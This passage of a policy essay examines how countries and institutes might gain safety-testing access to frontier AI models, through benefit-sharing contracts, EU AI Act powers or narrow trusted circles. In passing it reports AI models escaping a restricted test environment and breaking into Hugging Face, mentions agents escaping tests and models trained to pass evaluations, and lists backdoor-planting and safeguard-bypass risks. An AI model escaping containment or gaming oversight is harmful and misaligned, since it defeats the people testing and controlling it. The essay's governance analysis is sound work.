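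Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, such as a discount on an AI service, from what he calls power-sharing, which changes the balance between the two sides. Unmonitored access to the best American models would be power-sharing. He doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to give up its most advanced AI development, because China would fear that the United States could later break its word and keep the technology to itself. By this standard, a few weeks of supervised testing would count as benefit-sharing, because the tester would learn about the model but could not keep using it.

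Sharing could also make competition worse. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which technology transfers narrow the gap between the leader and a follower, giving the follower a reason to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. Testing that reveals how a developer built its model could have the same effect, so the terms of access would need to limit what a tester can learn about training methods.

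More recent work gives greater weight to development. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, define benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Countries that now risk missing out would receive technology, training and a share of the economic gains. The framework's third pillar is keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites WHO as a precedent for helping countries build their own capacity, which is separate from the exchange of viruses for vaccines. The paper also proposes AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks.

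### Where evaluators come in

Belfield makes the most direct comparison with access and benefit-sharing in biodiversity law, though only in a footnote. He writes that two agreements under the Convention on Biological Diversity can be seen as deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, developing countries provide genetic resources and receive benefits. Under the Cartagena Protocol on biosafety, they help prevent accidents that could also harm rich countries. He suggests that developing countries might similarly offer data for training AI models and efforts to prevent misuse within their borders. Neither deal would include permission to test a model, and he leaves the design of such deals to further research.

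Elsewhere, his plan requires countries to allow testing if they want chips. National institutes would evaluate models before release, perhaps with access to the weights. In time, the international agency's auditors might also visit data centres and run their own tests. A government would therefore be trading outside evaluators' access to its developers for chips. But international testers would gain access to American models only if the United States accepted the same inspections, and because it already has the chips, the offer would give it little reason to do so.

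Belfield expects inspections to take a long time to arrange. The IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. An AI developer would have similar fears about a visit to its data centre, and Belfield suggests limiting inspectors to checking whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment on randomly chosen chips.

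Under O'Keefe's plan, frontier models would be tested for dangerous capabilities before release, and national regulators would enforce the rules. Experts from a central organisation and from other member countries would check whether each government was enforcing them properly. These experts might only read the regulator's files, without getting access to any model.

The benefits that Justen says the United States could offer include a more modest form of participation, in which other countries add their own tests to those it runs on frontier models. Kenya's institute, for example, could send questions in Swahili and receive the scores. This would reveal much less about the model than direct access, so a host worried about security might accept it more readily. However, the institute would have to trust that the American side had run the test properly, and it could not follow up a surprising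 answer with a new question.

Justen also lists ways to make model access safer for the country that grants it. It could share a model one to three generations behind the best, choose a narrow model, train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers, slow it down or withhold information about how it works. These precautions suit an ally that wants to use the model, but most of them would undermine a safety test. An evaluator learns little about a new model by testing an old one, for instance. Monitoring the user and keeping the power to cut off access, which Justen also lists, would interfere with a test much less. A contract for testing therefore needs different terms from a contract for using the model, even if the same government receives both kinds of access.

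### An illustration: the testing contract

The two-part agreement below, including its time limits, is illustrative. Its structure copies the PIP Framework, which has one contract for moving viruses between laboratories (SMTA1) and another for companies that owe benefits (SMTA2). WHO's *Influenza* (2024) describes the framework's two objectives as equally important, and the two AI contracts would likewise take effect together.

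Suppose Kenya's institute wants to find out whether an American developer's next model gives help in Swahili that it refuses in English. The network of AI safety institutes would first need a body with the legal power to sign contracts, as WHO has. The developer would sign with that body once, and Kenya's institute would join by accepting the same terms. The American government would consent in advance to tests by any institute that had joined, as countries do for flu viruses under the PIP Framework. Belfield thinks developers would prefer some harmonisation of this kind because they do not want to arrange access differently for every institute or supply the same information repeatedly.

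The first clause would set the level of access. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) says developers' access decisions are often ad hoc and opaque. It proposes that companies measure the risks of different kinds of access, sort users into categories, and commit in advance to when each category will gain or lose access. The contract could turn this into a schedule. An institute in the network might get a version of the model without refusal training and with the filters off for at least 20 business days before release. It would also see the results of the developer's own tests on the same risks.

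Developers already give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic gives METR even deeper access. But both testers are American, and CAISI is part of the government that regulates the developers' exports. A developer might hesitate to give a foreign institute a model that will answer questions about weapons, so the schedule could start with the risks the institute is best placed to test.

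Security duties would increase with the level of access. Kenya's testers would work through a controlled connection to the developer's servers, where the weights would remain. The institute would name everyone with access, keep logs and isolate any test of an AI agent from the live internet. The contract should also require monitoring, as the July 2026 incident with AI agents at UK AISI shows.

The contract could use the five security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation, and described by Belfield. The top two are meant to protect against hostile states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third, which is meant to stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. Unless companies have improved much since then, requiring foreign institutes to be secure against state spies would hold them to a higher standard than the developer. Applying the same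 standard to both sides for the same material would make more sense.

Under the rules on onward sharing, Kenya's institute could not let anyone else use its connection to the model, but it could share its results with other institutes that had accepted the contract. Under SMTA1, laboratories record virus shipments in a public tracking system. Similarly, a log open to the developer and the institutes would record who had received each result. The most dangerous details, such as a working method for a cyberattack, could go only to the developer and to institutes that need them to protect the public.

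SMTA1 also discourages laboratories from seeking patents on the viruses they exchange. An equivalent agreement for AI would bar the institute from using the model's answers to train a rival model, and the developer from training its next model on the institute's private questions. A model trained on those questions might score well on the test without being any safer.

### The right to publish

Existing agreements are most useful as guides to publication terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, according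 to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

These rules protect an evaluator's conclusions better than its evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. The illustrative contract is meant to protect both. Kenya's institute could publish its conclusions without the developer's consent. The developer would have 30 days to propose redactions, which could cover only trade secrets or information that would help an attacker. The institute would mark each redaction and say whether the missing material affected the conclusion. Other institutes that had accepted the security rules could read the full text.

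The contract should separately limit how long the developer can delay publication. If the institute finds a way past the safeguards, publishing it at once could help attackers, so the developer should have time to fix the problem first, perhaps 90 days. But the developer should not be allowed to withhold the conclusion that a serious problem exists until after the model has gone on sale. Otherwise, the public would learn no more from a test before release than from one afterwards.

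### The benefits contract

The second influenza contract is harder to adapt to AI, because the company with a product to sell would be giving access rather than receiving it. Benefits would probably have to go both ways.

SMTA2's menu could still be useful, because countries and companies differ in what they can provide. A country whose institute tests models might choose at least two of these:

- report faults to the developer privately and help to check the repairs;
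- write tests that the developer would struggle to write itself, for example in local languages;
- lend specialists to joint tests;
- pay part of the cost of computing power;
- accept another institute's results and not demand a separate test of its own.

The developer would choose from a second list:

- give hospitals, banks and power companies in member countries early use of a model to find and repair weaknesses in their software;
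- provide computing power or training to institutes that lack them;
- charge public services in poorer countries less;
- pay a yearly contribution to the network's running costs.

In the example, Kenya's institute might supply its Swahili tests and report any faults it found. The developer might train two of the institute's staff and let Kenyan hospitals use the model for cyber defence. A member country without an institute would owe little or nothing but could still receive benefits from the common pool, as under the PIP Framework.

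The list consists mostly of services and payments that the developer can stop, which partly addresses O'Keefe's worry about countries that take the benefits and leave. None requires the developer to hand over model weights. Some also serve the host country's interests. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares tracking data on objects in space with other governments, including China's, because a satellite collision would be bad for everyone. Better defences in a foreign bank could likewise stop a cyberattack before it spread across borders.

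The first list may not be worth enough to a developer. A company that can already get its model tested in Britain and the United States may see little reason to owe benefits to anyone else. The last item on the list might matter most to it, since an accepted result could spare it many separate tests.

### Disputes and suspension

A court case could take longer than the whole test, so the contract would need a faster way to settle disagreements. Both sides could approve a small panel of experts in advance and clear them to see confidential material. The panel could then rule within ten days on whether a redaction was justified or whether the developer had provided the promised level of access. Time lost to the dispute would not count towards the 20 days. Disputes over money could go to ordinary arbitration because they are less urgent.

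The PIP Framework leaves suspension to WHO's director-general, but an AI developer would need to act faster if it saw someone copying a model or an agent escaping from a test. The contract could let the developer cut off access at once, provided it gave the panel its reasons within two days. If the panel found no breach or real danger, the developer would have to restore access and make up the lost time. An institute that broke the security rules would lose access until it corrected the problem, but its country's hospitals could keep using the model for defence unless they had broken rules too.

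The contract should also specify what happens if one side stops cooperating. Justen suggests agreeing on the consequences beforehand, for instance by placing something valuable in escrow with a third party who hands it over if a promise is broken. A developer could deposit a year's contribution when it signed and lose it if it withdrew access without one of the listed reasons. He also suggests proceeding in small, reversible steps. Kenya's institute might begin with a model already on sale, move on to a version without safeguards, and test an unreleased model only after both sides had kept their promises.

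Such penalties would work best against a developer that changed its mind. If the American government ordered the company to cut off foreigners, as it did in June 2026, the company would almost certainly obey and might fairly object to losing its deposit. The contract could require the government to give notice, or let the institute publish its findings so far, but only if the government had accepted those terms when it consented.

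## Two rival routes: legal duties and trusted partners

The testing contract sketched above assumes that countries should bargain for access. Some people think instead that the law should require developers to open their models, and that a government should never have to offer something in return for a safety test. The European Union has written this view into law. Others think most countries should not get access no matter what they offer, because each new tester gives thieves and spies another way to reach the models. That view is closer to how access works today in the United States and Britain.

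### The case for a legal duty

A company that sells a dangerous product creates the risk, so on this view it should let public authorities check the product and expect nothing in return. If Kenya or Germany had to offer something for a test, the burden of finding out about the danger would fall on the people exposed to it. In 2008, Holbrooke and Garrett made a similar objection when they condemned Indonesia for withholding a deadly virus.

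A bargain also leaves the developer to decide who gets access. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected companies and organisations because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test the model. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Politico he was deeply concerned that technology companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

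A law can bind companies that would never agree to a bargain. It also protects testers who find something embarrassing. Wählisch warned that an institute with voluntary access may lose it by criticising a developer too forcefully. A regulator can judge one model harshly and still demand access to the next.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office now enforces them, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, the trade news site PPC Land reports.

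The Office can first ask a developer for documents and hold a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards. If that is not enough, it can test the model itself. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 92*, it can do so if the documents do not show whether the developer is obeying the Act, or if it wants to investigate a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. A formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts could trigger an investigation into such a risk. Before testing, the Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. Its request for access must state the purpose, the deadline and the fine for refusing.

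Article 92 mentions access through an API and to source code, but leaves the details to a later regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, also lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that host it, the means to inspect and change its internal state while it is answering, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a developer cannot grant access but make it too slow for a large test. This access is at least as extensive as the employee-like access that Anthropic agreed to give METR.

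The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must check their security arrangements and consider whether they are independent of the developer, including whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The contract question could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, since METR and Apollo Research both have recent agreements with developers.

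A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In an urgent case, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

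In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. It also provides for routine independent testing, even when the regulator has no reason to intervene. Hurel and colleagues report that signatories commit to giving independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that such wording leaves developers a lot of room to decide what is sufficient.

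Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that have not signed the Code must still obey the Act, but they have to show that they do in another way.

The Commission began by requesting information from companies, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. In an open letter, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations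 and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The strongest access powers any regulator has published therefore remain largely untried.

### Where the duty stops

The AI Act applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, although testing is most useful before release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to the Act's text, published online by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks.

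Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined over Claude Mythos because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. But the Act can still apply to unreleased models. EU guidelines count even internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. A company that used an unreleased model to run its European customer service might therefore be covered, while one that used the model only to write code for its next model would have a better argument that the Act did not apply.

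A more alarming case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach caused real harm, but the models were still being tested, and the Act generally exempts testing before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that described the breach as a murky area for enforcement. Lawmakers could close the gap by starting the duty when a developer trains a sufficiently capable model, but they would then be claiming authority over research in another country with no sale in Europe to justify it.

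Even a clear right to inspect a model is of little use without people who can test it. Fine-tuning a model to reveal a hidden ability, for instance, takes engineers who have done it before. Soares reports that at the end of July the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups pressing for firm enforcement, thought the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

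The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding, according to The Decoder. It can pay above standard government rates, while the AI Office has lost candidates to other jobs during a hiring process that takes months. In April, UK AISI tested Mythos and published its assessment, although it had no legal power to demand access to the model. The Commission would not say whether it had access. The comparison is a little unfair because the EU could not yet enforce its rules, but it suggests that developers more readily give access to testers who can help them. Developers are also reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, according to the RUSI commentary. A company may be less frank about a weakness with an official who can fine it than with an adviser.

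The Office also has to decide what counts as passing. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still largely define what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper accepts that access is necessary, and mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the companies. But such a team could confirm that a developer followed its own rules without knowing whether those rules were strict enough. The paper proposes a public classification of these choices so that regulators could compare companies' decisions.

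For most countries, though, the harder problem is their small market. The EU's threat of fines works because developers want to keep selling there. Kenya could copy the AI Act word for word, but a company that earned little there might withdraw its product rather than hand over the weights. Kenyans would then lose access to the model but remain exposed to anyone abroad who used it against them. The RUSI commentary concedes that losing customers across the global South might not sway American companies or their government.

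Political pressure makes this worse. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A small country that depended on American trade or aid would have more to fear from such a threat than the EU would. Several small countries could pass the same law and enforce it together, as the EU's 27 members do, but that would take years.

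Governments outside the EU cannot simply rely on Europe's tests either. The Commission must protect business secrets, and its experts must keep sensitive information confidential, so other governments would see the public decision but little of the evidence. They might still benefit if the developer fixed a fault in the version it sells everywhere. Legal duties therefore help people in large markets most. They give the EU less reason to bargain for access to models sold there, but small countries still need a way to get access for testing, as does anyone interested in an unreleased model.

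### The case for a narrow circle

Supporters of narrow access point out that nobody can recall a model's weights once a criminal group or a hostile state has copied them. The thief can then remove the safeguards and use the model without supervision. If the purpose of testing is to prevent misuse, sharing the model with ten institutes when two could have tested it might instead cause it.

A model shared with trusted outsiders has leaked at least once. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone soon published the model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had vetted the recipients but not restricted what they could do with the files. The damage was limited because LLaMA was far weaker than today's frontier models and Meta later chose to publish the weights of its successors. A leak of a model with Mythos's hacking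 skills would be much more serious.

Hurel and colleagues, who retell this episode, have made the most detailed study of how an evaluator's access could go wrong. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts altogether, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff from frontier developers. The study identifies seven ways that access could cause harm:

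- someone steals a working copy of the model;
- someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar one;
- someone alters the model, for instance by planting a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour;
- someone finds a way past the safeguards;
- an evaluator exposes sensitive material by accident;
- an attacker steals an evaluator's password or other credentials;
- an evaluator's access stays open after the test has finished.

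Any of these could lead to what the study calls weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm. The study's main output is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access meaningfully helps an attacker, and "low" that it contributes little. The table gives some of the ratings, with a dash where the matrix has none.

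| What the evaluator gets | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from its methods | Tampering | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Sight of the weights and other internals | High | Medium | – | High |
| Power to change the internals | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High |

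The ratings support limiting access to a small group for two reasons. First, every kind of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only ask a model questions could collect enough answers to train an imitation, and OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this. Second, test findings can leak as well as models, and an attacker could follow the same list of successful jailbreaks that a developer uses to decide what to repair.

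But the ratings are expert judgements, and the study describes them as indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real incidents it cites did not involve safety evaluators. In one, attackers used credentials stolen from a chatbot supplier to take customer data from companies that used Salesforce's software. The study also left out testing by regulators, so it does not show how risky the AI Office's access would be.

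### What trusted partners should share

The danger from leaked findings also limits what members of the international network of institutes can safely tell one another. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share…*, weighs what the British and American institutes would gain and lose by sharing information with the other members. For each kind of information, she asks whether it is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or misuse AI. Her answers fall into three groups.

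The two institutes should share some things by default: lessons on how to run an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and testing software. These carry little risk and would help newer institutes catch up. The institutes should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, and test results once a model is on sale. For example, a method for drawing out a model's knowledge of pathogens would help a terrorist as well as a foreign institute.

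The last group covers what they should not share with the whole network by default. It includes pre-release test results, reports of cyber incidents at the companies, confidential details such as weights, and access to unreleased models. Thurnherr leaves open sharing some of this with individual allies. Under her scheme, Kenya's institute would learn how Britain tests models, but would not test an unreleased model itself or see the British results in time to act on them.

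Much of Thurnherr's argument is that an institute without legal powers depends on companies' goodwill for information. She recognises that this reason would weaken if the British and American institutes could compel companies to share information. Legal duties in the countries that host developers could therefore make wider sharing easier, although the risk of leaks would remain.

The American government has gone further in restricting access to a narrow circle. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary preview that lets the government see the most capable models before any other partner. The threshold that determines which models the order covers is classified, so foreign governments cannot know which previews they are missing. Ten days later, another order cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models.

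### Can more countries test safely?

Hurel and colleagues reject a blanket restriction on access and want developers to match the safeguards to the risks of each test. An evaluator who needs the weights could examine them in a secure computing environment that blocks data exports. Passwords could expire automatically when the test ends. Evaluators' staff could go through security screening, and contracts could require them to report a breach, or a newly found dangerous capability, within a set number of hours. The study assigns some of these duties to the developer and most of the others to the developer and evaluator jointly.

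As a hypothetical example, if each tester had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, and the leaks were independent, ten testers would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one. If better safeguards cut each tester's chance to 0.1%, all ten together would pose about the same risk as one tester without those safeguards. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and ten institutes that used the same faulty connection could all fail at once. Still, two testers with poor security could be more dangerous than ten with good security.

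The developer's own staff are also a source of leaks. In 2025 American prosecutors brought new charges against a former Google employee who allegedly stole information about the company's AI supercomputing centres to benefit Chinese firms. Foreign testers would add to this risk, but most tests would require far less access than an engineer has.

The two routes conflict over logging. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators' sessions be logged and reviewed, because unusual activity may be the first sign of a stolen password. The Commission's regulation lets the Commission order a developer to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's own tests. A developer that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them, but if nobody kept a record, an intruder using the tester's account might go unnoticed. The tester could keep the log itself and let an agreed third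 party open it after a suspected breach.

Even with better security, everyone outside the narrow circle still has to trust results they cannot check. The American testing centre, CAISI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and its staff report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Without published results, a government in Nairobi or Berlin cannot tell whether the centre found no problems, found some and had them fixed, or did not look for any.

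Publication only partly solves this. When UK AISI published its assessment of Mythos in April, it could not say for certain whether the model could attack well-defended systems. German officials worried about their banks would have wanted to try the model on copies of those banks' systems, and reading the assessment could not replace that. Thurnherr favours caution about sharing, but she also sees a danger in too little duplication, because institutes that all rely on the same methods may all make the same mistake. She thinks several institutes should scrutinise some results.

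The RUSI commentary also expects many countries left outside to rely more on open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Testing those models would not teach these countries about the closed models that an attacker might use against them.

The security case for restricting access is strongest for weights, training methods and working attacks, and much weaker for supervised queries to a model on the developer's own servers. Security is also no reason to keep the entry requirements secret. The RUSI commentary asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what a country can do if it is excluded. If the United States and Britain published a security standard and admitted any institute that met it, they could keep out careless testers without reserving access for their closest allies. Many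 institutes could not afford to meet such a standard alone, so help with the cost would be one of the more useful benefits a bargain could offer.

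## The objection that benefit-sharing creates dependence

Several writers on and from poorer countries think that benefit-sharing makes these countries dependent on richer ones for money, training or computing power. Dependence makes a country easier to pressure, so a bargain between unequal parties may entrench the inequality. In a recent practical test of this objection, the American government offered dozens of countries health aid and asked many of them for pathogen samples and data in return.

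### How sharing could create dependence

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the United States and China may share AI to win influence, as they do with foreign aid. A recipient would then be choosing an ally as well as a supplier. Middle powers have less to offer in AI than in aid, so a country that fell out with its supplier would have few alternatives.

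The article's evidence comes from health and outer space. Poorer countries have given researchers in rich countries access to their genetic resources, but have usually not received the resulting products, such as pandemic vaccines. The United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, yet poorer countries have been left behind in using space technology to develop their economies. These examples show that promised benefits may never arrive, but not that receiving benefits made a country more dependent. The article also does not discuss the PIP Framework, which has at least raised money.

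Dennis and colleagues list coercion as one of five challenges for AI benefit-sharing, because a powerful country could use benefits to push a weaker one into policies against its own interests. They point out that a government sharing AI for strategic reasons may welcome this leverage, but a country that wants control over its own technology would not.

The pressure would be greatest once a country relied on the benefit. Suppose Kenya's hospitals had used an American model for two years to find weaknesses in their software, and the American government threatened to end the service unless Kenya dropped a planned tax on technology companies. Losing the service would then hurt more than never having had it. O'Keefe wanted benefits that a provider could withdraw if the recipient broke its promises, but the power to withdraw them would also make this threat possible. Training for Kenyan staff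 would be harder to take back, so it would protect Kenya better but leave the provider with less recourse if Kenya broke its promises.

Hampton and colleagues argue that access and benefit-sharing has become a rhetorical device in health negotiations. Negotiators borrowed it from biodiversity law and came to equate it with fairness, which made other solutions harder to consider. Hampton and colleagues cite a judgement that it allows "business as usual" without changing who holds power or wealth. Many of the agreements are also confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they are fair. The argument is stronger for biodiversity, where there are three decades of results, than for influenza, where it relies on predictions of what would happen in a pandemic.

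### The American health agreements

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had funded health care in many poorer countries. In September it announced a replacement, the America First Global Health Strategy, under which it negotiates with each country separately. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) describes the resulting memorandums as five-year plans in which American funding falls and the partner government's health spending rises. The American templates also include separate agreements on sharing health data and specimens.

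Morich and colleagues counted 15 of these deals by January 2026. By 19 November, 36 countries had signed, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*. The 35 deals with published amounts are worth at least US$26.7 billion, about 40% of which comes from the recipient governments. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, calculates that signatories will on average get 58% less American health funding than in the 2024 fiscal year. Many countries therefore accepted new obligations in return for less American money.

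Some deals do not include samples, but at least 11 countries have signed specimen agreements, according to *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals*, an analysis by the American campaign group Public Citizen. The U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) shows what American negotiators first asked for, and the U.S. Department of State's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) with Mozambique shows how much Mozambique changed it.

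| Term | American template | Mozambique's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 25 years | 5 years |
| Deadline to start sharing after an American request | 5 days | 8 working days, with approval from a national authority |
| Who else may receive samples | Up to 10 American organisations | Any capable American organisation, with written notice to Mozambique |
| Access to a resulting vaccine or medicine | Priority after American domestic needs, if funds allow | The same, but Mozambique may use American aid to buy it |
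| If the country fails to share | It may lose aid | It may lose aid, but only after consultations |

The promised benefit is weak because a country gets priority only for a product developed "primarily" from its samples. Public Citizen points out that many products draw on samples from several places, so the United States could argue that no single country's samples were the primary source. The PIP Framework avoids this dispute by pooling the benefits.

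The penalty is more serious because it ties treatment that patients need now to samples for a future outbreak. A government that withheld a virus could lose funding for HIV medicine. If that government ended the agreement, the United States could still use the samples it already had.

*The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns of "structural dependency". The deals do not forbid countries from sharing samples with WHO, but sharing independently may become harder if the United States funds or hosts the systems that store the data, or restricts who else may see it. The template memorandum also asks countries to accept the American drug regulator's approval of products used in an outbreak. The South Centre says the United States does not commit to supplying products in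 return. This slightly overstates the case, because the specimen template contains a weak promise of priority.

American officials say the deals will make countries more self-reliant. Brad Smith, a State Department adviser, said in September 2026 that the 35 countries then signed up had promised to increase their own health spending by a combined US$10 billion or more. But Think Global Health found that in more than half of the texts with funding details, combined annual spending by the two governments is expected to fall between 2026 and 2030. A country could depend less on American money because it received less, without being better able to treat its patients.

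### Refusals and court cases

*Digital Colonialism* (Lerner and Barry-Jester, 2026) reports that Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer and digital rights expert, said his country faced exploitation if it accepted the American terms and deaths if it refused. Uganda stood to lose more than US$1 billion for treating HIV, malaria and other diseases, and it signed the agreement in December 2025.

Ghana refused a bilateral health deal with the United States. President John Mahama said in September 2026 that his cabinet had found the terms "humiliating". He objected to demands for information on pathogens and medical records, and to a clause that he said would stop Ghana's regulator from inspecting imported medical products. Zimbabwe and Namibia also refused, mainly over health data, according to *Despite The Deadline, US Bilateral Health Deals Not Ready For Implementation* (Cullinan, 2026).

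Zambia held out until it and the United States agreed to remove the clauses on specimens and patient data, and signed on 8 October 2026, according to Zimba (2026), in *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*. The United States is to contribute US$1.52 billion over five years. Zambia's health minister said that even the original draft had not mentioned minerals, but Public Citizen's *Trump Administration Global Health Agreements* reports that a draft made mining rights a condition of funding. Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer and still has a minerals deal to settle with the United States. It got better terms than its neighbours, according to Motsoeneng (2026), in *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*, but a country without copper might not have got them.

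Kenya was the first to sign, in December 2025, but said it had not agreed to share specimens. It would share data on request if its regulators approved and the data came from US-supported work, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*. Kenya's High Court blocked the deal that month over constitutional concerns. AllAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal allowed the deal to go ahead in October 2026 while the legal dispute continued, because a longer suspension could interrupt treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria.

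The appeal judges decided only what should happen in the meantime and left open whether the deal was constitutional. Their reasoning still supports the objection about dependence, because patients relied so heavily on the aid that the court would not keep the deal on hold while its legality was in doubt. The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026) reports that the privacy case was still running in late November, when the American envoy said that patient data under the deal was anonymised. Cullinan's *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (2026) notes that campaigners in the Democratic Republic of Congo have also gone to court, over a wider partnership agreement with the United States.

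Countries that signed had some room to negotiate. Public Citizen found that every country whose specimen-sharing terms were available had shortened the 25-year period, and that Lesotho's memorandum no longer included the penalty for failing to share specimens. But the results were uneven. If Kenya falls US$10 million short of its promised health spending, the United States can cut its aid by US$10 million, while the same shortfall could cost neighbouring Uganda US$20 million.

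### What the objectors want instead

One demand is for unconditional benefits, which Hampton and colleagues propose for medicines. In AI, rich countries or developers would help protect Kenya's hospitals from cyberattacks without asking for anything in return. They could no longer cite a broken condition as an excuse to withdraw the help, but Kenya would still rely on it and could still lose it. The American government dismantled USAID even though its aid came with few conditions.

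Wiaterek and Snoeij would keep sharing AI's benefits but have poorer countries help set the terms. They suggest that India could lead because it is a large market for technology companies and, as of April 2025, was OpenAI's second-largest. India might demand the means to build advanced AI locally as well as access to foreign models. Wiaterek and Snoeij also ask what poorer countries could claim if they acted together. Dennis and colleagues likewise recommend giving low- and middle-income countries a place in decisions about AI governance.

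The third demand is for countries to build their own capacity. In health, Hampton and colleagues recommend transferring technology and know-how to poorer regions before the next pandemic. African countries have created a shared platform for pathogen data, although the South Centre acknowledges that most of them still lack strong systems for sequencing and tracking pathogens.

In AI this demand is often for "sovereign AI", a country's control over the models, computing power and data it depends on. Calls for it grew louder after the American order against foreign users in June 2026. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that politicians in France, Finland and Germany called for Europe to rely less on American systems. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure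 can unplug it.

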